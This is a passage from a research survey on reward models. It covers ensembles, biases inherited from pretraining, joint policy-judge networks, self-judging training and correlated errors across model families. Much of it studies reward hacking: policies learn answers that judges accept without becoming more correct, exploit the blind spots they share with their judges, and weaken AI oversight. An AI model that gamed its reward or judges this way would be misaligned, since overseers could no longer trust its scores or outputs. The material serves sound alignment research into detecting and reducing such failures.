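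Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion with two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble all came from one pretrained model, while each member of a pretraining ensemble came from a different one. The pairwise loss leaves the zero point of the scores undefined, which could make combining scores from different members meaningless, so the team added a small penalty that pulled the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

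A standard formula explains why common pretraining limits an ensemble. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the average of k members has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

In an ensemble of five reward models, a correlation of 0.2 between members' errors reduces the variance to 36% of a single model's, while a correlation of 0.6 reduces it only to 68%. These correlations are illustrative, but with correlation ρ and single-model variance σ², adding members can never bring the variance below ρσ². Using members with different pretraining helps by lowering ρ.

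More cautious ways of combining scores have the same weakness. One of the team's rules subtracts the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean, so that disagreement lowers the reward. If one member wrongly gives a response 3 and the other four give it 0, the mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the reward is −0.6. If all five wrongly give it 3, the standard deviation is 0 and the reward stays at 3.

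The next table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the selected response above one from the original policy. Each ensemble in the table averages the scores of reward models with 3 billion parameters.

| Task | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

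The results for PPO were less uniform. On Reddit summaries with the weakest KL penalty and 770-million-parameter reward models, the trained policy's average score from the larger T5 model was 1.43 with a single reward model, 1.56 with a fine-tuning ensemble and 2.04 with a pretraining ensemble. With 3 billion parameters, the two ensembles led to almost the same score (2.36 and 2.37) when the reward was the mean of their members' scores, but the pretraining ensemble led to a higher score when the reward was the median. With 220 million parameters, even the pretraining ensemble led to reward hacking. Weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the policy's score from −0.34 to −0.82.

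Putting several reward heads on one network takes less compute than training separate reward models. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model worked about as well in PPO as three separate reward models, and better than a single one. If the separate models already share their pretraining, combining them in one network may lose little diversity. But the evaluator was a larger OPT model, which could have missed errors that both designs shared.

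### Habits that every member rewarded

Pretraining ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Eisenstein and colleagues examined policies trained against the reward models with 770 million weights and found that some patterns became stronger whether the policy was trained against the ensemble or a single member. In dialogue, the share of answers containing a list rose to about 50% for policies trained against the ensemble and against three of its members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers.

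The reported measurements cover only pretraining ensembles. Fine-tuning ensembles are less diverse, so they would probably encourage the same habits, but this is an inference.

The news summary task is the most relevant to hallucinations because its reward models judged whether a summary was consistent with the article. A short summary without numbers has fewer claims that could be wrong, much as Li and colleagues' policies became more precise partly by stating fewer facts. Both kinds of ensemble brought similarly small gains on this task. The researchers suggest that all the reward models gave higher scores to the same simple strategy of writing less. Varying the pretraining therefore helped least on the task closest to Llama 2's argument, although that argument was about knowledge of the world rather than consistency with a supplied text.

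Eisenstein and colleagues argue that some habits survive ensembling because an ensemble's members disagree usefully near their training data but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from it. The habit of writing lists is puzzling because lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so the labels showed no obvious preference for them. The cause could be a subtler pattern in the preference data or something common to all five pretraining runs.

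In later datasets, the labels are a more likely source of bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models and language-model judges chose the more structured of two responses 89.5% of the time. It traces such biases to the training data of widely used reward models. Overall, the features it studied had a correlation of 0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Changing the base would not remove a bias that comes from the preference data.

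### An evaluator with the same pretraining

Shared errors can also make reward hacking harder to measure. Eisenstein and colleagues raise this objection to an experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), who trained two reward models on separate parts of their preference data, then used one to train a policy and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Both reward models started from base models pretrained on the same data, so the evaluator may have overrated some of the same responses as the reward model used in training. The gap would then understate reward hacking.

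Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-64 test gives a rough idea of how large this effect can be. At 3 billion parameters, evaluators that shared the ranker's pretraining scored its choices at 2.63, while those with different pretraining scored them at 2.35. The effect could be a different size in Bai and colleagues' experiment, which used different models and data.

The T5 model used to evaluate the ensembles has a similar problem, because it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. The researchers therefore repeated the main comparisons with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those data. Ensembles again beat single reward models, but in best-of-32 on dialogue the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly. The PaLM 2 evaluation also showed more reward hacking in PPO than the T5 evaluation had. The two evaluators differed in both preference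 data and model family, so either difference could explain why the T5 model failed to detect some of the hacking.

The experiment measured errors that reward models share with each other, not errors they share with a policy. Its policies were the public version of T5 for summaries and a small PaLM 2 model for dialogue, and neither started from the five pretrained checkpoints used for the reward models. Reward models from one checkpoint might all overrate a kind of response that a policy from the same checkpoint rarely writes. That error would do little harm until training made the response more common.

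### Freedom and love

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) come closer to linking reward models with the policies they train. They studied ten public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, using 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The possible answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to classify words. Some express agency (individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills"), and others express communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

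Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The order reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, which rules out the possibility that the models give these words high scores in any context. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. In both groups, the ten highest-scoring tokens contained more communion words than agency words, with averages of 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models and 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based ones.

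A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. One family ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity higher than the other did for both the "best" and the "worst" questions. That looks more like a general preference for certain words than a difference in values.

The public reward models also differ in size and training, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same preferences in the language models themselves. They found them in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, in both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions. To compare two language models, they gave each possible answer the score

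½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. An answer with probabilities of 10% and 40% scores 0.25 × log 4, about 0.35. The first factor keeps the score near zero for tokens that neither model would write, even if one considers them a million times less likely than the other does. The researchers compared 21 pairs of instruction-tuned models, with Llama models of up to 70 billion weights and Gemma models of up to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size.

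A Gemma checkpoint is more likely to write "love", and a reward model built on Gemma tends to score "love" higher. If a developer uses Gemma for both the policy and the reward model, the two tendencies reinforce each other. For example, a policy might answer "love" three times as often as "freedom" before it is trained with a KL penalty of 0.05. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a reward model that scores "love" 0.05 higher than "freedom" multiplies that ratio by e, raising it from 3 to about 8. A reward model that scores "freedom" 0.05 higher reduces the ratio to about 1.1.

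Christian and colleagues did not run this experiment, and preferring love to freedom isn't an error. But the same arithmetic would apply to a false answer if a checkpoint makes it likely and a reward model built on that checkpoint scores it too high.

### How long the difference lasts

To observe the preferences during training, Christian and colleagues built their own reward models from the small instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, using the same data and settings for both. The gap between the two sets of preferences was widest at the start. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took about 100,000 pairs.

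The reward model built on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its differences from the other two were more persistent. They remained after more than 100,000 pairs, and seemed to widen in the run with 77,000 pairs.

The training method might prolong such differences. These runs used LoRA adapters, which leave the inherited weights in place, so full fine-tuning might erase more of them. The researchers also tested public reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and still found a large gap between those built on Llama and those built on Gemma. That team had deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

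Christian and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Murthy and colleagues (2026) with a similar result for language models trained through RLHF. The base model's effect was largest at the start, then shrank but did not disappear.

A reward model can inherit a preference from its base model even though its scoring head starts with random values. One plausible explanation is that the head learns a general direction for "good answer" from the training pairs, and different checkpoints place the same words at different points along it. If "love" is at 2 and "freedom" is at 1 in Gemma's hidden state, and the reverse is true in Llama's, a head that gives this direction a positive weight will score "love" higher in the Gemma-based reward model and "freedom" higher in the Llama-based one. This could happen even if the training pairs were all about computer code and travel advice. Christian and colleagues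 say that interpretability research is still needed to establish how the values pass from one model to the other.

### Preference for the base model's own text

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models favor text written by their own base model. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank them. Reward models from each base ranked text from that base, or from the same lineage, slightly higher than the other reward models did. This preference was statistically significant and remained when the researchers compared only reward models with the same training data.

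Preference data had a separate effect on the rankings. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data ranked Tulu's answers higher than those trained on the Skywork data did. The Tulu data include responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, so a reward model can learn the policy's style even if it starts from another checkpoint. Because Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the same pretraining, the difference between those two groups must have arisen after pretraining.

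In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in five public reward models and found little sign that the base mattered. For each of 4,800 responses, they measured how probable the text was under one language model compared with a panel of others, then correlated this measure with the reward. A positive correlation means the reward model tends to give higher scores to text typical of that language model.

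All five reward models leaned most toward the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37, although none was built on it. For the four whose base was on the panel, the correlation with that base's style ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. A reward model built on Qwen3 8B leaned toward Llama 3.1's style (0.17) about as much as the two built on Llama 3.1 did (0.11 and 0.19). The common lean toward Qwen2.5 could come from the preference data. The text that Qwen2.5 finds probable may also be better, and the measure does not separate style from quality.

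The two studies measured different things, and a reward model could slightly favor its base's own answers while correlating only weakly with the base's style. Fein and colleagues warn that this preference could inflate a policy's reward regardless of quality. In PPO, however, adding 0.2 to the score of everything the policy writes also raises its average score by 0.2, so training doesn't change. The bonus affects training only when it varies between responses, for example if it discourages the policy from moving away from its original style. It is a more direct problem when a developer uses the reward model to compare the policy with a rival, as Meta did with Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT.

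### Which traits fade

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* that preference training can override differences between base models. They added short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." to the start of responses and measured how the reward model's choices changed. Before preference training, each base model had its own pattern; for example, Flan-T5-Large favored "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on advice from Reddit, reward models built on different bases all tended to favor "woman" among the gender statements and "black" among the racial ones.

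A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice preferred a response containing "I am a woman." to an otherwise identical response without it in 98.8% of cases. The direction of the preference depended on the dataset. Reward models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data generally preferred responses with no such statement, probably because the data consist of machine-written answers, where a claim to be a person looks out of place.

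Kumar and colleagues' evidence for convergence has two weaknesses. First, they asked the untrained models which response was better and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2", so some of the initial variety may reflect how poorly these models handle such questions. Second, the bases converged more in the direction of the bias than in its strength. On legal advice, adding gender statements changed accuracy by an average of 5.3 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and 13.9 for GPT-J.

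The Reddit datasets each had on the order of 10,000 examples, far fewer than the 100,000 pairs Christian and colleagues needed, so the amount of data does not explain why these differences faded while those between "freedom" and "love" lasted. A more likely explanation is that the Reddit data contained more information about personal statements. The pairwise loss changes the weight of a feature only when the two responses differ in it. Reddit users often mention who they are, so the comparisons may have trained every reward model to score such statements similarly. Few ordinary preference pairs differ in whether an answer values independence or friendship.

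*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports results that also fit this account. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct assigned the harmful response a higher probability in 24.8% of 799 test pairs. A reward model built on it and trained on only 1,000 pairs about medicine scored the harmful response higher in 87.6% of the same test pairs. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first compares probabilities and the second compares reward scores, but the change is large.

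Inherited skills seem to last longer than inherited preferences that the training data directly address. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on successive versions of Tulu 3 8B inherited the changes in its abilities. From the SFT version to the final one, accuracy on factual questions rose slightly, while accuracy on safety fell from 89.8% to 86.4%. Reward models built on Qwen models also inherited their strengths in mathematics. Ahrabian and colleagues found large differences between bases, but caution that their preference dataset was small and that larger ones might change the results.

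If the same logic applies to facts, a shared misconception should last unless the preference data include comparisons that expose it. Most obscure facts never appear in a preference dataset, so 100,000 pairs on other subjects may do little to correct misconceptions about them. None of these studies tested this directly.

Some faults appear in reward models regardless of their base model. Fein and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when the correct answer begins with "I'm not entirely sure, but". They also took questions that each reward model had judged correctly, added a wrong answer suggested by the user, and counted how often the model switched to that answer.

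| Reward model | Base | Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges | Switches to the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 points | 31% |
| Skywork V2 | Qwen3 8B | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork V2 | Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Allen Institute | Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6 points | 58% |
| OpenAssistant | DeBERTa v3 large | 9.4 points | 63% |

The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models switched at similar rates despite their different bases, while the two Llama-based models switched at very different rates. Training therefore seems to matter more than the base for this fault. The fault is also a clear example of unused knowledge, because the reward model had picked the right answer when the user made no suggestion.

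Any of these reward models would reward a policy for sounding certain, and replacing the base would not solve the problem. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedging more simply, by finding a direction in the hidden state that separates hedged answers from direct ones and removing it before the head computed the score. The loss of accuracy fell to less than 2 points in the four newer models, and the DeBERTa-based one came to favor hedged answers slightly. The same technique did not work reliably for agreement with the user, because reducing deference to wrong suggestions usually reduced agreement with right ones too.

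## Experiments with one network as both policy and judge

A reward model copied from the policy's checkpoint stops sharing weights with the policy once training begins. Some researchers have instead used one network for both roles, so an update to the policy can also change the judge. If shared knowledge helps a judge catch errors, it should help most in this setup, because the judge also has whatever the policy has just learned, but the setup should also do the most harm if shared blind spots are the bigger problem.

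### The 2019 attempt

Ziegler and colleagues hoped that reinforcement learning would give the reward model extra training and keep it "strong enough that the policy cannot exploit it". A joint network would also save computation, because the policy and the reward model could share hidden states.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports several failed attempts to train one network as both policy and reward model. The reward model had at most 60,000 labeled samples, while the policy had 2 million training episodes, or at least 33 per label. Staying accurate as a reward model through so many policy updates required many passes over the labels, which caused the network to overfit. The paper gives no accuracy figures. It attributes the failure to having too few labels, so the result doesn't show whether a joint network would overlook the policy's errors.

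### Labels from an answer key

Later systems avoid the shortage by labeling the policy's own attempts automatically. In *SPARK*, Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on problems with known answers. The network writes several answers to each question, and a rule gives 1 to those that match the answer key and 0 to the rest. The policy learns from these scores. The system then reuses the attempts to train the same network to judge whether an answer is right, pick the better of two, and correct a wrong one.

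The answer key anchors the judge and also supplies the policy's reward. In Liu and colleagues' equations, the reward for solving a problem comes from the rule, so better judging can help the policy only through the shared weights, and the policy gets no reward for fooling the judge. They nevertheless describe a loop in which a more accurate judge gives the policy better training signals.

The experiments compared training a model to solve problems, to judge solutions, and to do both. The table gives average scores on mathematics and on reward model benchmarks for a text-only model and for one that also takes images as input.

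| Training | Text model: mathematics | Text model: judging | Image model: mathematics | Image model: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| Solving only | 51.8 | 44.4 | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Judging only | 51.6 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Both | 53.2 | 46.0 | 56.5 | 52.7 |

A developer who trained two separate networks would get the mathematics score from the "solving only" row and the judging score from the "judging only" row. The joint network beat that pair by 1.3 to 1.4 points in mathematics and by 1.7 to 4.0 in judging, which modestly supports Ziegler and colleagues' hope. The separate text judge was a weak baseline, though, because judging practice alone left it worse at judging than the untrained model. The benchmarks also consist largely of other models' responses, so they don't measure how often the network accepts its own mistakes.

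In another test, Liu and colleagues had models check their own answers and revise any they judged wrong. This lowered the untrained image model's average in mathematics from 49.1 to 39.9, which they attribute to frequent misjudgments. The same procedure raised the average of the model trained only on solving from 55.2 to 56.6.

### Judges that influence the policy's reward

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, came closer to the 2019 design, because their judge is a scoring head on the policy's own layers. Their network, built on Qwen2.5-7B, translates planning tasks from English into a formal language, and a conventional program called a solver then searches for a plan. The same network also repairs failed translations. About 95% of the weights serve all three roles. The head learns to predict whether the solver will succeed, with an extra penalty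 for confident false acceptances, and the policy's reward is

R = b + λs

where b is 1 if the solver succeeds and 0 if it fails, s is the head's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much that score counts.

Zhang and colleagues argue theoretically that sharing weights limits reward hacking. They consider small changes to the weights that raise the policy's reward without making its output more correct. With separate networks, the largest expected gain from such a change grows with the square root of the number of weights in the policy. With a shared network, it grows at most with the square root of the number of weights used only by the policy. If those were 5% of the policy's weights, the gain would be about 22% as large (√0.05 ≈ 0.22), ignoring constants.

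The proof assumes that training the other two roles constrains every change to the shared weights. That is doubtful for a shared blind spot, because the judge's training corrects an error only if the solver reports a failure, and the solver can find a valid plan for a mistranslated task. The system solved 70.8% of tasks on average but only 66.3% faithfully, so in 4.5% of tasks it found a plan for a problem other than the one described. The solver labels these as successes, and the judge learns to approve them. The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights, because it was with methods that prompt GPT-4o, the best of which solved 35.5%.

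Long research reports have neither an answer key nor a solver. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to write these reports, choose the grading criteria and assign the grades. The judge gets outside input from evidence it looks up and from GPT-5.2, which periodically adjusts the rules for evaluation, such as the minimum number of searches. But the judge's reward is based on how similar the conclusions are in eight reports on the same question, so it would be high even if all eight repeated the same misconception.

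Zhu and colleagues' ablations remove or freeze parts of the system but don't compare one network with two. When they froze the report writer and trained only the judge, the share of valid citations fell sharply. They attribute this to the judge learning to choose superficial criteria that led to similar reports. In one setup, the full system raised this share from 36% to 66%. But with much more training data, the policy exploited the judge's blind spots and the reports became less accurate, so the researchers recommend stopping training early.

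*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives only part of the judging to the policy. One Qwen3-8B network writes both the answers and the grading criteria, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B model applies the criteria. When the criteria fail to separate a varied set of answers, the system saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and rewards new criteria for widening the gap between them. If the old criteria ranked a false answer highest, the new ones are rewarded for increasing its lead. The system averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the next-best method. The main ablations varied which answers the system used and when it switched roles, but kept the shared network.

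### Self-play without an answer key

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tests what a policy learns from its own verdicts without an external anchor. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, then judged them without an answer key. DPO training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou ran this cycle twice and used the correct answers only to audit the results. To leave room for errors, Zhou had the policy answer with its reasoning mode off and return only a final answer and a short explanation.

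With Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B, changing only the random seed, and audited 256 new questions each time.

| Run | Accepted by the Gemma judge | Correct | Wrong answers accepted by a Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
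| 1 | 65.2% → 81.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 61.7% |
| 2 | 65.6% → 86.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 63.8% |
| 3 | 65.2% → 59.8% | 24.2% → 23.0% | 34.5% → 31.0% |
| 4 | 65.2% → 81.6% | 24.2% → 25.4% | – |
| 5 | 65.2% → 64.1% | 24.2% → 24.2% | – |

In three of the five runs, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in the number of correct answers. The other two runs showed no such rise, so this kind of training doesn't always lead to reward hacking. The last column covers a Qwen3-4B judge that was not used in training. It also became much more likely to accept wrong answers in the two affected runs it reviewed, so the policy was not just exploiting a flaw specific to Gemma.

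The judge accepted more wrong answers mainly because the answers became more convincing, rather than because changes to its weights made it more lenient. When Zhou froze the original Qwen3-4B as the judge, the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 65% to 89%. In another control, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy hardly changed.

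The risk depends on how often the policy is wrong, because the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let Qwen policies reason at length, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, where the policy started at 89%, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were true. The large effects come from arithmetic experiments in which Zhou deliberately weakened the policy, and these results provide little evidence about factual errors.

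### Changing the judge or making it solve first

The judges in the next table reviewed Qwen3-4B's answers to the full test set of 1,319 questions. The first five read each answer before judging it. In the last row, Qwen3-4B solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the system accepted the policy's answer only if the two answers matched.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Right answers accepted after training |
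|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, solving blind | 1% | 1% | 97% |

Using a judge from a different model family did not reliably help. Llama accepted fewer wrong answers than the policy's own model did, but it also rejected about a third of the right ones. Gemma was as lenient as the policy's own model. In a separate experiment, Zhou trained the Qwen policy against the Llama judge from the start. The gap between acceptance and accuracy was 40 points, about a third smaller than the 61 points when the policy judged itself. The gap may have shrunk only because Llama is stricter.

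Requiring several judges to agree didn't solve the problem either. As with ensembles of reward models, agreement helps little when the same answers fool every member, and here training made such answers more common. Suppose two judges each accept 90% of persuasive wrong answers and 10% of clumsy ones. If half of the wrong answers are persuasive, both judges accept 41% of all wrong answers. If training makes every wrong answer persuasive, the figure rises to 81%. Zhou proves that this weakness affects any rule in which an extra acceptance never counts against an answer, provided the judges respond to the same kind of persuasiveness. One such rule is majority voting over a single model's verdicts, which *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes for open-ended questions.

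Blind solving also worked on the Gemma policy's answers. In two of the runs, the Qwen judge had accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers, but it accepted only 0.5% and 1.0% when it first had to solve the problems without seeing the answers. The difference in model family can't explain this improvement, because the same Qwen model had accepted most of the wrong answers in those runs when it read them first. A different family wasn't necessary either. In the Qwen experiment, the policy's own model rejected nearly all the wrong answers once it solved the problems blind, so the weakness lay in judging after reading a persuasive answer.

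The judge can see the answer it is scoring and still reject nearly all wrong ones if it commits to its own solution first. On 128 questions, the Qwen judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution before scoring, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before any comparison.

Extra computation may explain some of the benefit. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the blind solver could write up to 2,048 with its reasoning mode on. Checking whether two answers match is also a stricter test than asking for a verdict, because a persuasive explanation can't change whether the numbers are equal.

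Blind solving doesn't remove shared misconceptions, because the solver accepts a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptances therefore can't exceed its own errors on those questions. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when allowed to reason, which limits false acceptances to about 7%, and its few mistakes rarely matched the policy's. The same model answered only 21% correctly without reasoning, so most of the policy's errors came from not using an ability it had. The solver would still accept false facts that it had also learned, and Zhou acknowledges that the method assumes largely independent errors. Changing the model family could therefore help with false facts, although it did little against persuasive arithmetic.

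The judge must also be able to solve the task. On programming problems, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs and measured how far their acceptance rate exceeded the share that passed hidden tests. When judges first committed to their own solution, this gap fell from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but rose from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

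Zhou also used the blind solver's verdict as the training reward. False acceptances stayed near zero in all three runs for each policy, but the policies didn't become more accurate. The Gemma policy started at 24.2% correct and ended between 21.1% and 25.8%. Rewarding true correctness in the earlier control had raised accuracy by only about 3 points, so the training may have been too short for any reward to help much.

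### From written verdicts to scoring heads

A standard reward model reads the response before scoring it, as Zhou's ordinary judges did. It never writes its own answer, so a prompt can't make it commit to one before reading the response. Persuasive wrong answers could therefore mislead it in the same way.

Zhou's effect may differ in size for a reward model initialized from the policy. Zhou's judges had only instructions, while a scoring head learns from thousands of labeled comparisons, which may include convincing wrong answers that labelers marked down. PPO also usually includes a KL penalty and runs for much longer than Zhou's two rounds of DPO, and these two differences could change the size of the effect in opposite directions.

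Results for one kind of text-generating judge don't always hold for another. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges trained to reason before a verdict with judges trained to give only the verdict on creative writing. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed tests at every size studied, but the order often reversed when the judges supplied rewards during training. Reasoning before a verdict also differs from solving a problem independently, and a creative prompt has no single answer to match.

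A reward model that only outputs a score can still gain some of the benefit of written evaluation. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model for image editing that learned from both preferences and written evaluations, then scored images without writing anything. As a training reward, it improved an image editor by 1.00 and 0.50 points on two benchmarks, compared with 0.45 and 0.26 when GPT-4.1 provided the reward. But it still takes the finished image as input, so it lacks the independence that made blind solving effective.

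A developer could give a scoring head some of that independence by having another model answer the prompt first and adding that answer to the head's input, much as POLAR takes a reference answer as input. The head would then need training comparisons in which agreement with a correct independent answer predicts the label. Otherwise, it could keep rewarding persuasive prose without using the added answer.

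## How far errors coincide within and across model families

A developer who builds the reward model on a checkpoint from another model family hopes that it will make different mistakes from the policy. A family is a set of models from one developer with a similar design and overlapping training text. The benefit depends on how many of a model's errors are specific to its family. Several teams have estimated this by giving many models the same questions, and found that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

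### Counting shared mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so their rate of agreement is a misleading measure of shared errors. Suppose two models answer 900 questions with four options each, and each gets a random 90% right. On average, both are right on 729 questions and both are wrong on 9, and on 3 of those 9 they pick the same wrong option by chance. They therefore agree on 81% of the questions.

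Now suppose each model gets only 60% right. Both are right on 324 questions and both are wrong on 144, and on 96 of those 144 they pick the same wrong option. They agree on only 47% of all questions. But when both are wrong, they give the same answer 67% of the time, twice the 33% expected if they chose at random among three wrong options.

This last rate, agreement when both models are wrong, is the main measure used by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. It is only one part of the false acceptance rate. If a reward model accepts a wrong answer exactly when it would have given that answer itself, then

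share of wrong answers accepted = P(reward model is wrong too) × P(same answer when both are wrong)

where both probabilities refer to questions the policy got wrong. Changing the family could lower either factor.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA that covers all the questions and corrects for accuracy:

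CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and questions with m options, the expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

The pair with 90% accuracy scores 0 because its agreement is exactly what chance predicts. The pair with 60% accuracy would agree on 41.3% of questions by chance but agrees on 46.7%, so it scores about 0.09. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two answers count as similar. CAPA also rises when two models are right on the same questions more often than chance predicts, so it measures shared knowledge as well as shared errors.

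### Mistakes that unrelated models share

Kim and colleagues analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on HELM. Random choice would give 13% and 33%. The chance rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options.

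The researchers then used a regression to estimate how the rate depends on the models' origins and accuracy. The table shows the rates their coefficients imply for different kinds of model pairs.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among wrong options | 13% | 33% |
| Different origins, average accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Same company, average accuracy | 46% | 62% |
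| Same company and architecture, average accuracy | 54% | – |
| Different origins, both one standard deviation above average accuracy | 45% | 74% |

On the Hugging Face questions, the rate falls from 54% for a related pair to 40% for an unrelated one, which removes about a third of the excess over chance. If the reward model is also wrong on half of the policy's errors, an unrelated one would accept 20% of those errors, compared with 27% for a related one. The gain is useful, but most of the overlap remains. This calculation assumes that related and unrelated reward models are wrong equally often on the policy's errors.

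Accuracy can affect agreement between models as much as shared origin does. On HELM, being one standard deviation more accurate than average adds far more to a pair's agreement than coming from the same company. On Hugging Face, the regression implies that two unrelated models would need to be two standard deviations more accurate than average to agree as often as an average related pair (54%). A developer who switches to a stronger model from another family may therefore lose some of the independence the switch was meant to provide.

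Models from different companies may also be closely related without this being publicly known. Llama 3.2 90B, which can read images, and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time on HELM, as one would expect if Meta built one on the other. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, did so 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them.

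Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options would tempt almost any test-taker. The researchers acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, so some of the agreement between unrelated models may come from the questions rather than from what the models learned in common.

### Judges and models that err alike

Goel and colleagues tested whether a judge model grades answers more leniently when they come from models similar to it. They had 39 models answer 8,707 exam questions, once as multiple choice and once as free text. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

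As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Across all the models, each judge's acceptance rate rose with its similarity to the model being judged. The correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. The pattern also held for similar models from other families, so choosing a judge from a different family doesn't guarantee independence.

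*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) used 12 models from four families to check one another's solutions, and separated wrong answers accepted from right answers rejected. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often the checker accepted wrong ones, both within families and across them. Strong reasoning models gained most from a checker in another family. These results are better evidence of shared blind spots than a higher acceptance rate at a given accuracy, which could also come from rejecting fewer right answers.

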